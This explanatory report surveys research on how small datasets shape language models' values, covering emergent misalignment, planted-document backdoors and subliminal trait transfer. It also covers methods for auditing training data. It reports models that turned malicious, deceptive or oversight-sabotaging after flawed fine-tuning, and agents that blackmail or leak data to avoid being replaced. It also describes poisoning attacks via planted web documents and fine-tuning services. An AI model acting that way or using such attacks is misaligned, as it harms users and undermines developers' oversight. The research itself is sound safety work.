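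The shipping game is simple and artificial, and Baines and colleagues ran most versions of the experiment only once. They expect AI companies to have better methods than the public ones used in the study. A deep concern for honesty may also be harder to train away than an arbitrary rule about crews. But a company training on hundreds of thousands of tasks could easily have flaws in 2% of those in some area without knowing it.

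Training a model on certain documents before fine-tuning may limit the harm that flawed examples do. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 120 billion weights on documents about a special research mode, marked by an invented word. The documents described AIs that could behave badly in this mode but behaved well outside it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on more than 18,000 examples of dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, with the invented word in each prompt. When they removed the word, the model gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning without the documents. The first model also kept harmless habits from the examples, such as answering in German.

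The separation was incomplete, since prompts similar to those in the bad examples brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the invented word. The method did not work reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights. A simpler technique did better overall. It put an instruction to give harmful advice into the training prompts, so that the model would be less likely to learn the behaviour as a default, and left the instruction out after training.

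### Would a capable model distrust such training?

All of these methods rely on text that a developer has had written to influence the model. The essay *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that this might work on today's models and fail badly on more capable ones. Language models are good at inferring where a text comes from, so a capable model might notice that millions of documents about kind AIs sound alike and that nothing else in its training data refers to them. It would also know from genuine sources that AI companies worry about controlling their models. The author fears that it would then adopt a different role from fiction, the child who finds out that its parents raised it on lies and rebels. Such a model might scheme against its developers, and the early training would have made this character hard to remove.

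In the discussion below the essay, one critic replied that there was no evidence for any of this, and thought a model that began with good values was less likely to resent its training than one that acquired them later under pressure. Another doubted that a model would understand its situation well enough during pretraining to draw such conclusions. This critic argued that by the time it did, it would have learned from many kinds of synthetic text and would have no particular reason to object to the stories about AI. The author answered that news reports of events that never happened, unlike synthetic mathematics, are meant to change a model's picture of the world.

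The best evidence in this exchange concerns factual beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 70 billion weights on 40,000 synthetic documents for each of 24 false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. The model used most of these claims in practical tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. It usually defended them when another model argued the opposite, and it kept to them even when the researchers told it that it had just been trained on something false. One of the critics added that the apparent reliability of a document's source made little difference in this study.

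Training instilled claims much less firmly when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept a false law of gravity used it to solve problems but could also identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Its internal activity also differed between such claims and things it had learned normally. The essay's author expects more capable models to treat synthetic stories about AI in the same way, because they will have learned more about the world and will detect more contradictions. The author points out that Tice and colleagues used 11 billion tokens of synthetic text, hundreds of times as much as Slocum and colleagues, so results from small datasets may not apply. Both points are reasonable grounds for expecting the training to have less effect as models improve, but they don't show that it would produce hostility, and the author describes the argument as speculative.

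The worry applies most strongly to deliberate deception, such as Millidge's proposal to teach models about security flaws that don't exist. It applies less to Anthropic's documents, because the constitution they discuss is real and much of the rest is openly fictional. Anthropic told the model writing them not to invent facts about the world or attribute statements to real experts. But it also asked for documents that could pass for ordinary internet text, so the method still involves some pretence.

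Both sides liked the idea of telling the model during training what the documents are and why they are there. The first critic doubted that this would make the documents less effective. Researchers could check by training two copies of a model on the same stories, plainly labelling the stories for only one copy, and comparing how the copies behave and what they conclude when they learn how their developers trained them. Another suggestion was to give more weight to genuine writing that encourages cooperation between people and AI. That would remove the pretence, but there may not be enough such writing.

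## How few examples can change a model's values?

In the shipping game, a few conflicting examples were enough to change what the models did. That game was artificial, but since 2021 researchers have found that small datasets can also change a model's behavior in more ordinary conditions. Their results are directly relevant to the idea that a system that learns slowly will also change slowly.

### Eighty texts and a thousand examples

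GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had only been pretrained and often wrote prejudiced or abusive text. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, tried to correct this with 80 questions and answers. They first wrote down the positions they wanted the model to take on eight kinds of sensitive subject, such as political opinion and standards of beauty. Seventy of the questions covered broad topics, including housing policy in San Francisco, and ten covered subjects on which the model had done badly. The answers were 40 to 340 words long, so together they contained at most about 27,000 words.

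When asked who the most beautiful person was, the original model described an old man with grandchildren, while the fine-tuned model replied that it depended on whom you asked. Human raters, who did not know which model had written each answer, scored from 1 to 5 how well it matched the intended position. Fine-tuning raised the average score from 2.55 to 4.35 on human characteristics and behaviour, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. Solaiman and Dennison also fine-tuned a control model on 100 well-written passages from books and Wikipedia. It became less abusive too, but not by as much, so good prose explains only part of the improvement.

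Only 6 of the 40 test questions resembled a question in the training set. Solaiman and Dennison guess that the model was drawing on pretraining text that already expressed the behaviour they wanted. The 80 answers would then have taught it which of the many behaviours in that text to imitate. This would also explain why the method worked best on the largest models. They add that, because the corpus is so broad, "nearly any position could theoretically be supported" in the same way.

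Two years later, in *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in all, to turn a pretrained model with 65 billion weights into a working assistant. They took three quarters of the examples from online forums and how-to sites and wrote most of the rest themselves. For 43% of test prompts, human judges thought the assistant's answers were at least as good as those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They also tended to prefer it to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In further tests, more varied prompts and better answers improved the results, but adding more examples of the same kind hardly helped.

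Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis": a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. By alignment they mostly meant being a helpful assistant, and only 13 of the 1,000 examples dealt with harmful requests. Those 13 taught the model to refuse some requests, but not reliably. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with a malicious purpose, and it did worse when the purpose was implicit.

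Later research supports part of the hypothesis. *Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models via Data Sampling* (Khera, Ghosh and Dutta, 2024) found that training on human preferences brings rapid gains that soon level off. It also found that training on a well-chosen tenth of a dataset or less worked about as well as training on all of it. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more post-training.

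*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* accounts for both observations by measuring the shortest program, including any data, that gets a model to a given score. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough, about the size of a small picture. Before post-training, models often needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores. Post-training cut this by several orders of magnitude, making abilities the models had gained in pretraining much easier to use. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the result applies to values only by analogy.

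### Emergent misalignment

A small dataset can also change a model's values by accident. In 2025, Betley and colleagues were the first to demonstrate emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and looked for it in eight further subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each subject and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned separate models on each set of answers and gave them 44 test questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. They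 counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or encouraged something illegal or unethical.

Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which were often absurd.

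In the controls, models trained on correct answers to the same questions did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning alone was not responsible. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training reacted in much the same way, so losing that training was not the cause either. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes another control from the original experiments, in which the model did not become misaligned when the training data made clear that the insecure code was for educational purposes. Showing students a security flaw is not wrong, so the same kind of code no longer suggests a malicious author.

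Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, and it became misaligned in several subjects. A reward is a single number, which is too little information to describe a malicious character, so they infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about gaining control or violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but a developer who relied on the 44 standard questions would have missed the change because the model gave no misaligned answers to them.

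### How few bad examples are enough

Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI fine-tuned a version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights on about 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Training on a random 5% of the examples, or about 295, had at least as large an effect. Training on 1%, or 59 examples, had a smaller effect when the model saw each example only once. When the researchers repeated examples to keep the amount of training constant, the most influential 1% produced most of the effect and the least influential 1% produced almost none.

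To find the influential examples, researchers estimated how each one would shift the model's weights and compared this with the shift that would make misaligned answers more likely. One selection of 5% of the examples led to a misalignment rate of 60%, and another led to 20%. Removing the least influential fifth of the full dataset raised the rate from 45% to almost 55%, because the remaining examples were more influential. The most influential examples also differed between models. The number of bad examples in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much harm they will do.

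The rest of the dataset also matters. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied the proportion of wrong answers. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but in coding it took 75%. The health figure is 1,500 wrong answers, about five times the 295 that were enough in Paulo and colleagues' study. The two teams used different models and graders, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that correct examples offer some protection against wrong ones. That protection may be less complete than the scores imply, because at 5% wrong answers an internal pattern associated with misalignment had already become more active, even though the model gave no misaligned responses.

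The format of training data can also have a large influence on how much misalignment it causes. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers showed this by rewriting the prompts in three datasets, for example from coding requests to requests for advice, while keeping the content the same.

### Reversing the damage

Good examples can change a model's values as quickly as bad ones. Wang and colleagues took the model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it on secure ones. After 120 examples, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%. Training it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%, even though the insecure programs had nothing to do with health. However, the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure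 programs. Some other kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to normal even after longer training.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason to be careful with such numbers. They trained a model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to correct the model's behavior, and it stayed well behaved through the second round of risky advice. But the researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they used answers of similar length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. Their experiment used different data from OpenAI's and does not refute OpenAI's result, but it shows that an apparent change in a model's values may partly reflect something as superficial as the length of its answers.

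The examples that misaligned a model can also help to repair it if the model is trained to match a well-aligned model's predictions on them. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), researchers did this with 800 such examples, training the misaligned model to match the probabilities that a well-aligned teacher model gave to every possible next token. Misalignment fell to nearly zero. Although the text was unsafe, the probabilities carried the teacher's own tendencies, much as a teacher model's preference for an animal can pass to a student model through lists of numbers.

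### Why narrow training spreads

To explain the effect, Wang and colleagues compared the internal activity of GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning. They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break this activity down into 2.1 million separate patterns. Ten of these had the strongest control over misalignment. The most powerful responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it in the misaligned models removed much of the bad behaviour.

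One suggested explanation is that pretraining exposes a model to many characters, and fine-tuning can make it more like one of them. A model trained on bad medical advice can reduce its training error by imitating someone who would give such advice, and it picks up that character's other habits as well. Some of the reasoning models referred to a "bad boy persona" while working out their answers. This explanation fits the earlier finding that models learn to misbehave generally unless their training penalises it.

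Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar patterns in four open models to a sample of a million web documents, where they found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning a model on synthetic questions and answers based on this content reliably misaligned it, but fine-tuning on the human-written documents themselves did not. Training on stories about villains is apparently much less harmful than training on answers a villain would give. This may help explain why Tice and colleagues found that negative stories about AI did so little harm on their held-out questions.

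What a model learned before fine-tuning seems to affect the details of the outcome. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on questions before harmful fine-tuning to partly predict how well aligned its answers to the same questions would be afterward.

But a change of character may not fully explain the misbehaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. Researchers asked models to answer questionnaires in various roles and checked whether the answers still differed as they should. If this damage accounts for much of the misbehaviour, the model has partly lost a skill, and not every malicious answer is evidence of a new aim.

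### Planted documents

All these experiments change a model after pretraining. Someone could also try to influence pretraining itself by adding documents to the web, though trillions of tokens of ordinary text might outweigh them. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this with the planted documents mentioned earlier. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more clean text.

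The number of planted documents needed was nearly constant, so more clean data gave no added protection. A hundred were too few for any of the models, and 250 were enough for all of them, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Their text made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

This is weaker evidence about values than it may seem. The planted behaviour was harmless nonsense produced after a particular phrase, and nothing else in the corpus taught the model to respond to that phrase differently. A large corpus does contain many examples of people being honest or dishonest, which could compete with planted examples about honesty. The researchers do not know whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and they note that more complex attacks have proved harder to carry out.

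### Explaining the examples

Developers can use the same sensitivity to teach good values, provided the model draws the right lesson from the examples. To help with this, Li and colleagues designed model spec midtraining, which trains the model on documents explaining the reasons behind the spec before it sees any examples.

Li and colleagues' simplest experiment used a set of conversations in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. An assistant might answer this way because it values affordable things, favours American culture, or simply likes certain cheeses. The researchers wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. They trained two copies of a small model, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations.

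The two copies ended up with different values. The copy trained on documents about affordability also preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly, so both steps contributed.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. In tests much like Anthropic's blackmail scenario, a company's email agent could try to avoid being replaced by leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger. Their spec explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning conversation was a single exchange without tools, so the training examples looked little like the tests.

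| Training | Misaligned actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

The documents also reduced the number of examples needed. The researchers kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the example conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, the models needed roughly 40 times fewer conversations in one case and 60 times fewer in the other to reach about the same result. When the conversations included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B needed about ten times fewer. With enough of these conversations, it did equally well without the documents, but both versions were then so close to zero misalignment that the test could not show which was better.

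Using 40 times fewer examples doesn't necessarily reduce the total amount of training text. If a conversation averages 500 tokens, cutting 80,000 conversations to 2,000 removes 39 million tokens, about as many as the documents contain. The method replaces demonstrations with explanations. People only have to write and check the spec, because a model can turn it into millions of tokens. The usual procedure, as Baines and colleagues describe it, is to break a spec into separate claims and generate many kinds of document about each one. A mistake in a few pages of the spec would presumably spread through all of these documents.

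Li and colleagues compared a spec of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that added more detailed rules. Both longer versions improved behaviour. Models trained on the five rules alone sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding explanations reduced this from 20% to 2%, while adding more rules reduced it only to 12%. These results agree with Anthropic's finding that examples work better when they include reasons.

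Google DeepMind has since adapted the method for Gemini 3 Flash and reports that the example conversations helped traits carry over to unfamiliar situations. The effects of training on documents alone may be less durable. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) found that the advantage from its documents disappeared after 5,000 unrelated instruction-training examples.

### Rewarding good traits

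OpenAI's research on beneficial traits is roughly the positive counterpart to its work on bad advice. Rewarding good traits in a small share of the reinforcement learning data improved a model's behaviour well beyond the subjects that data covered, even though the model had not first been trained on documents to prepare it.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the improvement with prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, such as one that gives inaccurate medical advice. These prompts lowered its performance less than that of a comparison model trained with the same amount of computing. Prompts that asked for helpful behaviour worked equally well on both models. The training seems to have made the model harder to turn towards harm without making it less responsive to prompts in general.

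Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. A model that had been through no reinforcement learning became much worse at health questions and declined severely on tests of alignment in other subjects. The model trained on beneficial traits declined slightly less on health questions and far less on the other tests. They call this evidence preliminary because the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so the protection may have come partly from reinforcement learning in general rather than from training on beneficial traits.

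### Choosing between learned patterns

Most of these results make sense if a few examples help a model choose between patterns it has already learned from a vast amount of earlier data. A model needs a lot of data to learn how a helpful doctor or a malicious adviser talks across thousands of subjects, but once it has learned both patterns, it can take very little data to choose between them.

A simple calculation shows why. Imagine a learner that is trying to work out whether it should answer as a helpful adviser or a malicious one. After each example, it updates the odds:

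new odds = old odds × (chance of this answer from the malicious adviser ÷ chance of it from the helpful one)

Suppose the learner starts out a million to one against the malicious adviser. The helpful adviser gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, and the malicious one does so half the time. Each dangerous answer then multiplies the odds in favour of the malicious adviser by 50. Four in a row multiply them by about 6 million, which makes that adviser the more likely of the two. If the starting odds had been a thousand times higher, at a billion to one, the learner would have needed only two more examples.

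Good answers shift the odds less than dangerous ones, because a malicious adviser also gives plenty of them. Each good answer roughly halves the odds that the adviser is malicious, so it takes nearly six to cancel one dangerous answer. That might be why a minority of wrong health answers was enough to misalign a model. Insecure code is weaker evidence of malice because well-meaning programmers write it all the time. This fits the higher proportion of bad examples needed in coding. Real networks adjust their weights in small steps instead of updating odds this neatly, which is one reason they need hundreds of examples where the imaginary learner needs four.

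A few examples can select a pattern only if the model has already learned it. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had to learn biology from new material because filtering had removed it from their training data, and a handful of examples would not have been enough. Solaiman and Dennison expect their method to work less well for cultures poorly represented in the pretraining data. A developer who wants unusual values, or values for situations nobody has written about, may need to teach the model the pattern first. Model spec midtraining can be seen as a way to do this, using documents that make the model more likely to interpret later examples as intended.

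### Whoever supplies the examples

Small datasets are cheap, so Solaiman and Dennison hoped that communities with little money could use them to adapt models to their own values, with people checking every example. They are just as cheap for someone who wants a model to spread propaganda. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could submit harmful examples through a company's fine-tuning service, and that wrong answers that otherwise look innocent could get past its safeguards. People could also damage a model's values by accident, for example by fine-tuning it on years of their own careless code.

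Developers have some advantages over other people who supply examples. They can mix good examples with bad ones, test the result and decide who may fine-tune their models. They also usually train the model last before release, which matters when a short round of training can undo the one before. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can train the model after the developer has.

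These experiments greatly weaken the argument from slowness for pretrained models. GPT-4o needs far more data to learn than a person does, yet training on 6,000 flawed programs gave it malicious tendencies, and training on 120 good ones nearly removed them. The argument still has some force where a new aim would require knowledge or concepts the model lacks. It may also apply to stray documents in pretraining, since ordinary stories about villains did not reliably cause misalignment even when researchers fine-tuned models on them directly.

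Some models resist bad examples, but the experiments do not suggest that slow learning is the reason. The safeguards that worked were including correct answers in the same dataset, giving the bad answers an innocent context, and rewarding good conduct in earlier training. A developer could use any of these with a model that needs less data, but would have fewer examples in which to notice a mistake.

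## Can people inspect training data well enough to oversee it?

People can check training data before a model learns from it, which makes the data attractive for oversight. But reading a dataset only helps if it lets people predict what a model will learn, and the experiments on values give some reason to doubt that it does. Training on stories about villains did little harm, even though the stories looked alarming, but training on bad advice about cars led a model to suggest robbing a bank.

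### Reading a corpus

*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens, which is fairly ordinary for a current model. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 530 million hours to read it all. Finishing within a year would take about 265,000 full-time readers, whose wages at $30 an hour would total about $16 billion.

Software is far cheaper. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) used a classifier with 500 million weights to label 23.6 billion web documents, containing 24 trillion tokens, by topic, type of page, complexity and quality. This took about 90,000 AI chip-hours, so a thousand chips could do it in under four days. If a chip costs $2 an hour, the total is $180,000. The classifier had learned from the labels of a model 64 times its size. Using the larger model for everything would take roughly 64 times as much computing and cost about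 $11.5 million, which a leading AI company could easily afford.

Deciding what the software should look for and what to do with the results is harder. If a classifier flagged one document in a thousand, people would have about 24 million documents to check. At two minutes each, this would take one person nearly 400 years of full-time work.

Reading a random sample is more manageable, but it can only rule out common problems. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of the 23.6 billion documents and find nothing wrong. They can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 documents are bad, but that means up to about 7 million could be bad. If someone had planted 250 documents in the corpus, enough to create a hidden weakness in the experiments described earlier, the sample would have about a 1 in 9,400 chance of including any of them.

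### Patterns across a whole dataset

Even people who read every training example can miss what a model will learn from them together. Google DeepMind ran into this problem while training Gemini 3 Flash to have a list of positive traits. For midtraining, its researchers generated synthetic Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers about a world in which Gemini already had the traits. For fine-tuning, they had a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, invent situations that called for a particular trait and write a user's request for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered each request with the trait in its instructions, then revised the answer in a separate conversation to express the trait better without exaggerating it. The researchers removed the instructions before training so that Gemini 3 Flash would learn to show the traits without being told to.

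The training conversations were single exchanges, mostly about difficult personal decisions, and the researchers chose four tests that differed from them. In one, the model played a therapist whose client tried over many turns to get it to confirm a delusion. In another, an auditor model had five turns to provoke the model into violating a trait. The other two tested agents under pressure to break rules or facing a threat to their autonomy. The training conversations improved behaviour on all four tests, with gains from mild to significant, and the midtraining documents helped on most of them. General abilities hardly changed in the final versions, though earlier attempts at midtraining had often damaged them badly.

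One of the traits was "appropriate agency", which the team tried to teach with examples in which the model asked for clarification of vague requests. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when a user asked "What is 1+1?" It had seen too few requests that didn't need clarification. The K2 team had a similar problem with its coding records, in which the files were always in the same folder.

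The DeepMind team then built a procedure for finding such patterns before training:

1. A language model reads batches of examples and lists any structure, phrasing or behaviour that keeps recurring.
2. Software merges the lists and drops any pattern that turned up in only one scan.
3. A language model checks a larger sample for each remaining pattern and counts how often it occurs.

The researchers found, for example, that too many answers in the training data began by validating the user's feelings. They suspected that this was making the model more willing to confirm delusions, so they removed all of these examples and retrained it. The model did about as well as before on the delusion test, so their suspicion was probably wrong. They also removed answers that opened by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user. Both habits became less common in the model's own answers but did not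 disappear. Validating openings fell from 26% to 20% of its answers, and openings that directly agreed or disagreed fell from 52% to 41%.

The scan is useful because it finds patterns that nobody thought to look for, which an ordinary classifier can't do. But the researchers had to retrain the model to find out how a pattern would affect its behaviour. The scan also depends on a language model detecting the pattern in the text.

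### Traits with no visible sign in the data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment in which a student model picked up a teacher model's preference for an animal from the teacher's numbers, and they named the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. Software discards any answer that contains anything besides numbers. The researchers then train the student, a copy of the teacher without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names cats.

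*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a single direction in the model's internal activity. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activity in that direction, which also slightly changes the numbers it chooses. The student can predict those numbers better by shifting its own activity the same way, and this shift makes it love cats too. When the researchers cancelled the shift in the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Adding a direction to the model's activity could not produce some preferences, such as those for raccoons and frogs, and students did not pick these up from numbers either.

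This explanation suggests that the teacher and student need to be closely related, because the same shift would affect the numbers differently in another model. Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer between models that started training from different random weights. Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile even within one model. It depended on the settings of LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the prompt began with the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them.

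Later experiments suggest that most of these conditions are less strict than they seemed. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small teacher and student models with different settings, and compared each student with control students whose teachers had no special preference. They found some transfer in every setup they tried, including one where they trained all the weights, but the transfer was much stronger when teacher and student were the same model.

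| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the teacher's favourite animal. The strongest transfers between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability, so a developer might never see effects that large in practice. The experiments also tested only harmless preferences for animals, trees and colours. Avoiding closely related teachers therefore still looks like a sensible precaution with this kind of data, though not a complete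 one.

It may help less with a method that developers increasingly use in post-training, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each possible next token. Tang and colleagues tried this starting from ordinary web text and removed passages that mentioned the animal. The preference still passed to the student, and students did not consistently learn more from a teacher built on the same model. It passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including some pairs from different generations of the Qwen family. Someone reading the training text would see only what the student had written, because the teacher's influence was in the probabilities, which few people would think to inspect.

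Statistical checks could sometimes find the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred at the same frequencies. Student models from one family still acquired 40 to 92% of the preference, and those from another acquired 5 to 36%. An auditor who compared the teacher's numbers with those from an unmodified copy might therefore notice a difference in frequencies, but could not tell from it that the teacher had a preference for cats.

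### Tracing behaviour back to data

People can wait until a model does something strange and then look for the training examples responsible, rather than try to predict what a dataset will teach. The simplest method is to search for matching words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a model's answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data. It takes only about 4.5 seconds per answer because the team sorted the corpus alphabetically from every starting point, which lets the software find a phrase much as a person finds a word in a dictionary.

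A matching phrase shows where a model could have seen the words, but as Liu and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the document caused the answer. Small changes to the text can also make the search miss matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that the search performed poorly on passages of code longer than 15 tokens with renamed variables.

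Influence functions try to measure cause. They estimate how a model's output would change if its developer left out one training example and trained it again. The estimate has roughly this form:

influence = g(output) · H⁻¹ · g(example)

Here g is the direction the weights would have to move to make a piece of text more likely, and H describes how the training error curves around the finished weights. A training example gets a high score if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that makes the output more likely. Researchers can't calculate H exactly for a large model, so they approximate it.

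*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested four tracing methods by retraining a small model 400 times on different parts of a dataset and comparing the results with each method's predictions. A correlation of 1 would mean that a method ranked the results perfectly.

| Method | What it uses | Correlation with real retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The complete training run, step by step | 0.98 |
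| SOURCE | A few saved stages of training | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The finished model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The finished model, with compressed records | 0.18 |

MAGIC is extremely accurate, but it needs a special training run that saves enough information to work backwards through every step. This is practical for fine-tuning but very hard for pretraining. The methods that scale best to large datasets are the least accurate.

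Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on pretraining in *Under the Influence*, using models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then trained a second model on the remaining data. When only the first model had learned the pattern or fact, they knew the removed sentences were responsible and could check whether the tracing methods found them. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern. For reflexive words such as "himself", at most 30% did, while a simple keyword search got 100%. For facts, at most 35% of the tracing methods' ten highest-scoring sentences contained the fact.

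Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, for example, a method might return sentences that mentioned only Paris. Sometimes there may be no small set of documents to find. Removing the sentences about a fact, along with many that mentioned only half of it, reduced the share of facts the models got right by only a few percentage points, from 18.8% to 15.1% in one corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% in another. The models could apparently still get many answers right from indirect evidence or by elimination.

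These models were trained on less than a thousandth as much text as today's largest models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats calculating influence functions as intractable at its scale and instead retrieves training text that resembles the output. Tracing works better on small, specific tasks. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model from the *Deep Ignorance* experiments on 130 million tokens, mostly about biosecurity, and used a tracing method called MAGIC to find the tokens that contributed most to its knowledge of the subject. Removing the top 10% reduced the model's performance on hazardous questions roughly 21 times as much as removing a random 10%. A developer could use results like this to improve a training-data filter.

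### Persona vectors

Tracing starts from behaviour that someone has already noticed. Persona vectors let developers check data for a particular trait before training. To make one, researchers collect a model's internal activity while it gives answers that show the trait, such as malice or flattery, and while it gives answers that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages. For each training example, they then calculate

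score = persona vector · (activity on the example's answer − activity on the model's own answer)

A high score means the example would pull the model towards the trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, such scores can catch examples that ordinary AI content filters miss.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) compared this method with influence functions on four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Half of each dataset was harmless. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the persona vector and 1,161 seconds with influence functions, not counting the time needed to approximate H. A simpler version, which skips the comparison with the model's own answer, took 57 seconds. If web documents took as long to score as these examples, scoring the 23.6 billion documents in *Essential-Web* on the same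 hardware would take about 370,000 hours with the simpler version and about 7.6 million hours with influence functions.

The simple version also worked well on real data. Fine-tuning a model on a public set of conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its score for malice from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When the researchers used only the 5% of conversations with the safest persona-vector scores, the model followed instructions just as well and its malice score was 0.8.

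Persona vectors did worse when harmful examples did not resemble the trait. On a dataset of wrong answers to school mathematics problems, the simple version sometimes failed completely to find them. This weakness is important because people would also struggle to see why a wrong sum might make a model malicious. Influence functions were more reliable on this dataset, and a combination of the two methods did best. Like any classifier, a persona vector also finds only the trait that somebody chose to measure.

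### What outsiders can see

Developers can use all of these methods on their own data, but the public usually can't. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audited what developers disclose about pretraining for 41 models from 17 families, nearly all with a detailed technical report. For 27 of the models, developers had released the weights but little of the material used to make them. For the other 14, they had provided substantial access to the training code and data, or enough information about them for others to repeat the work.

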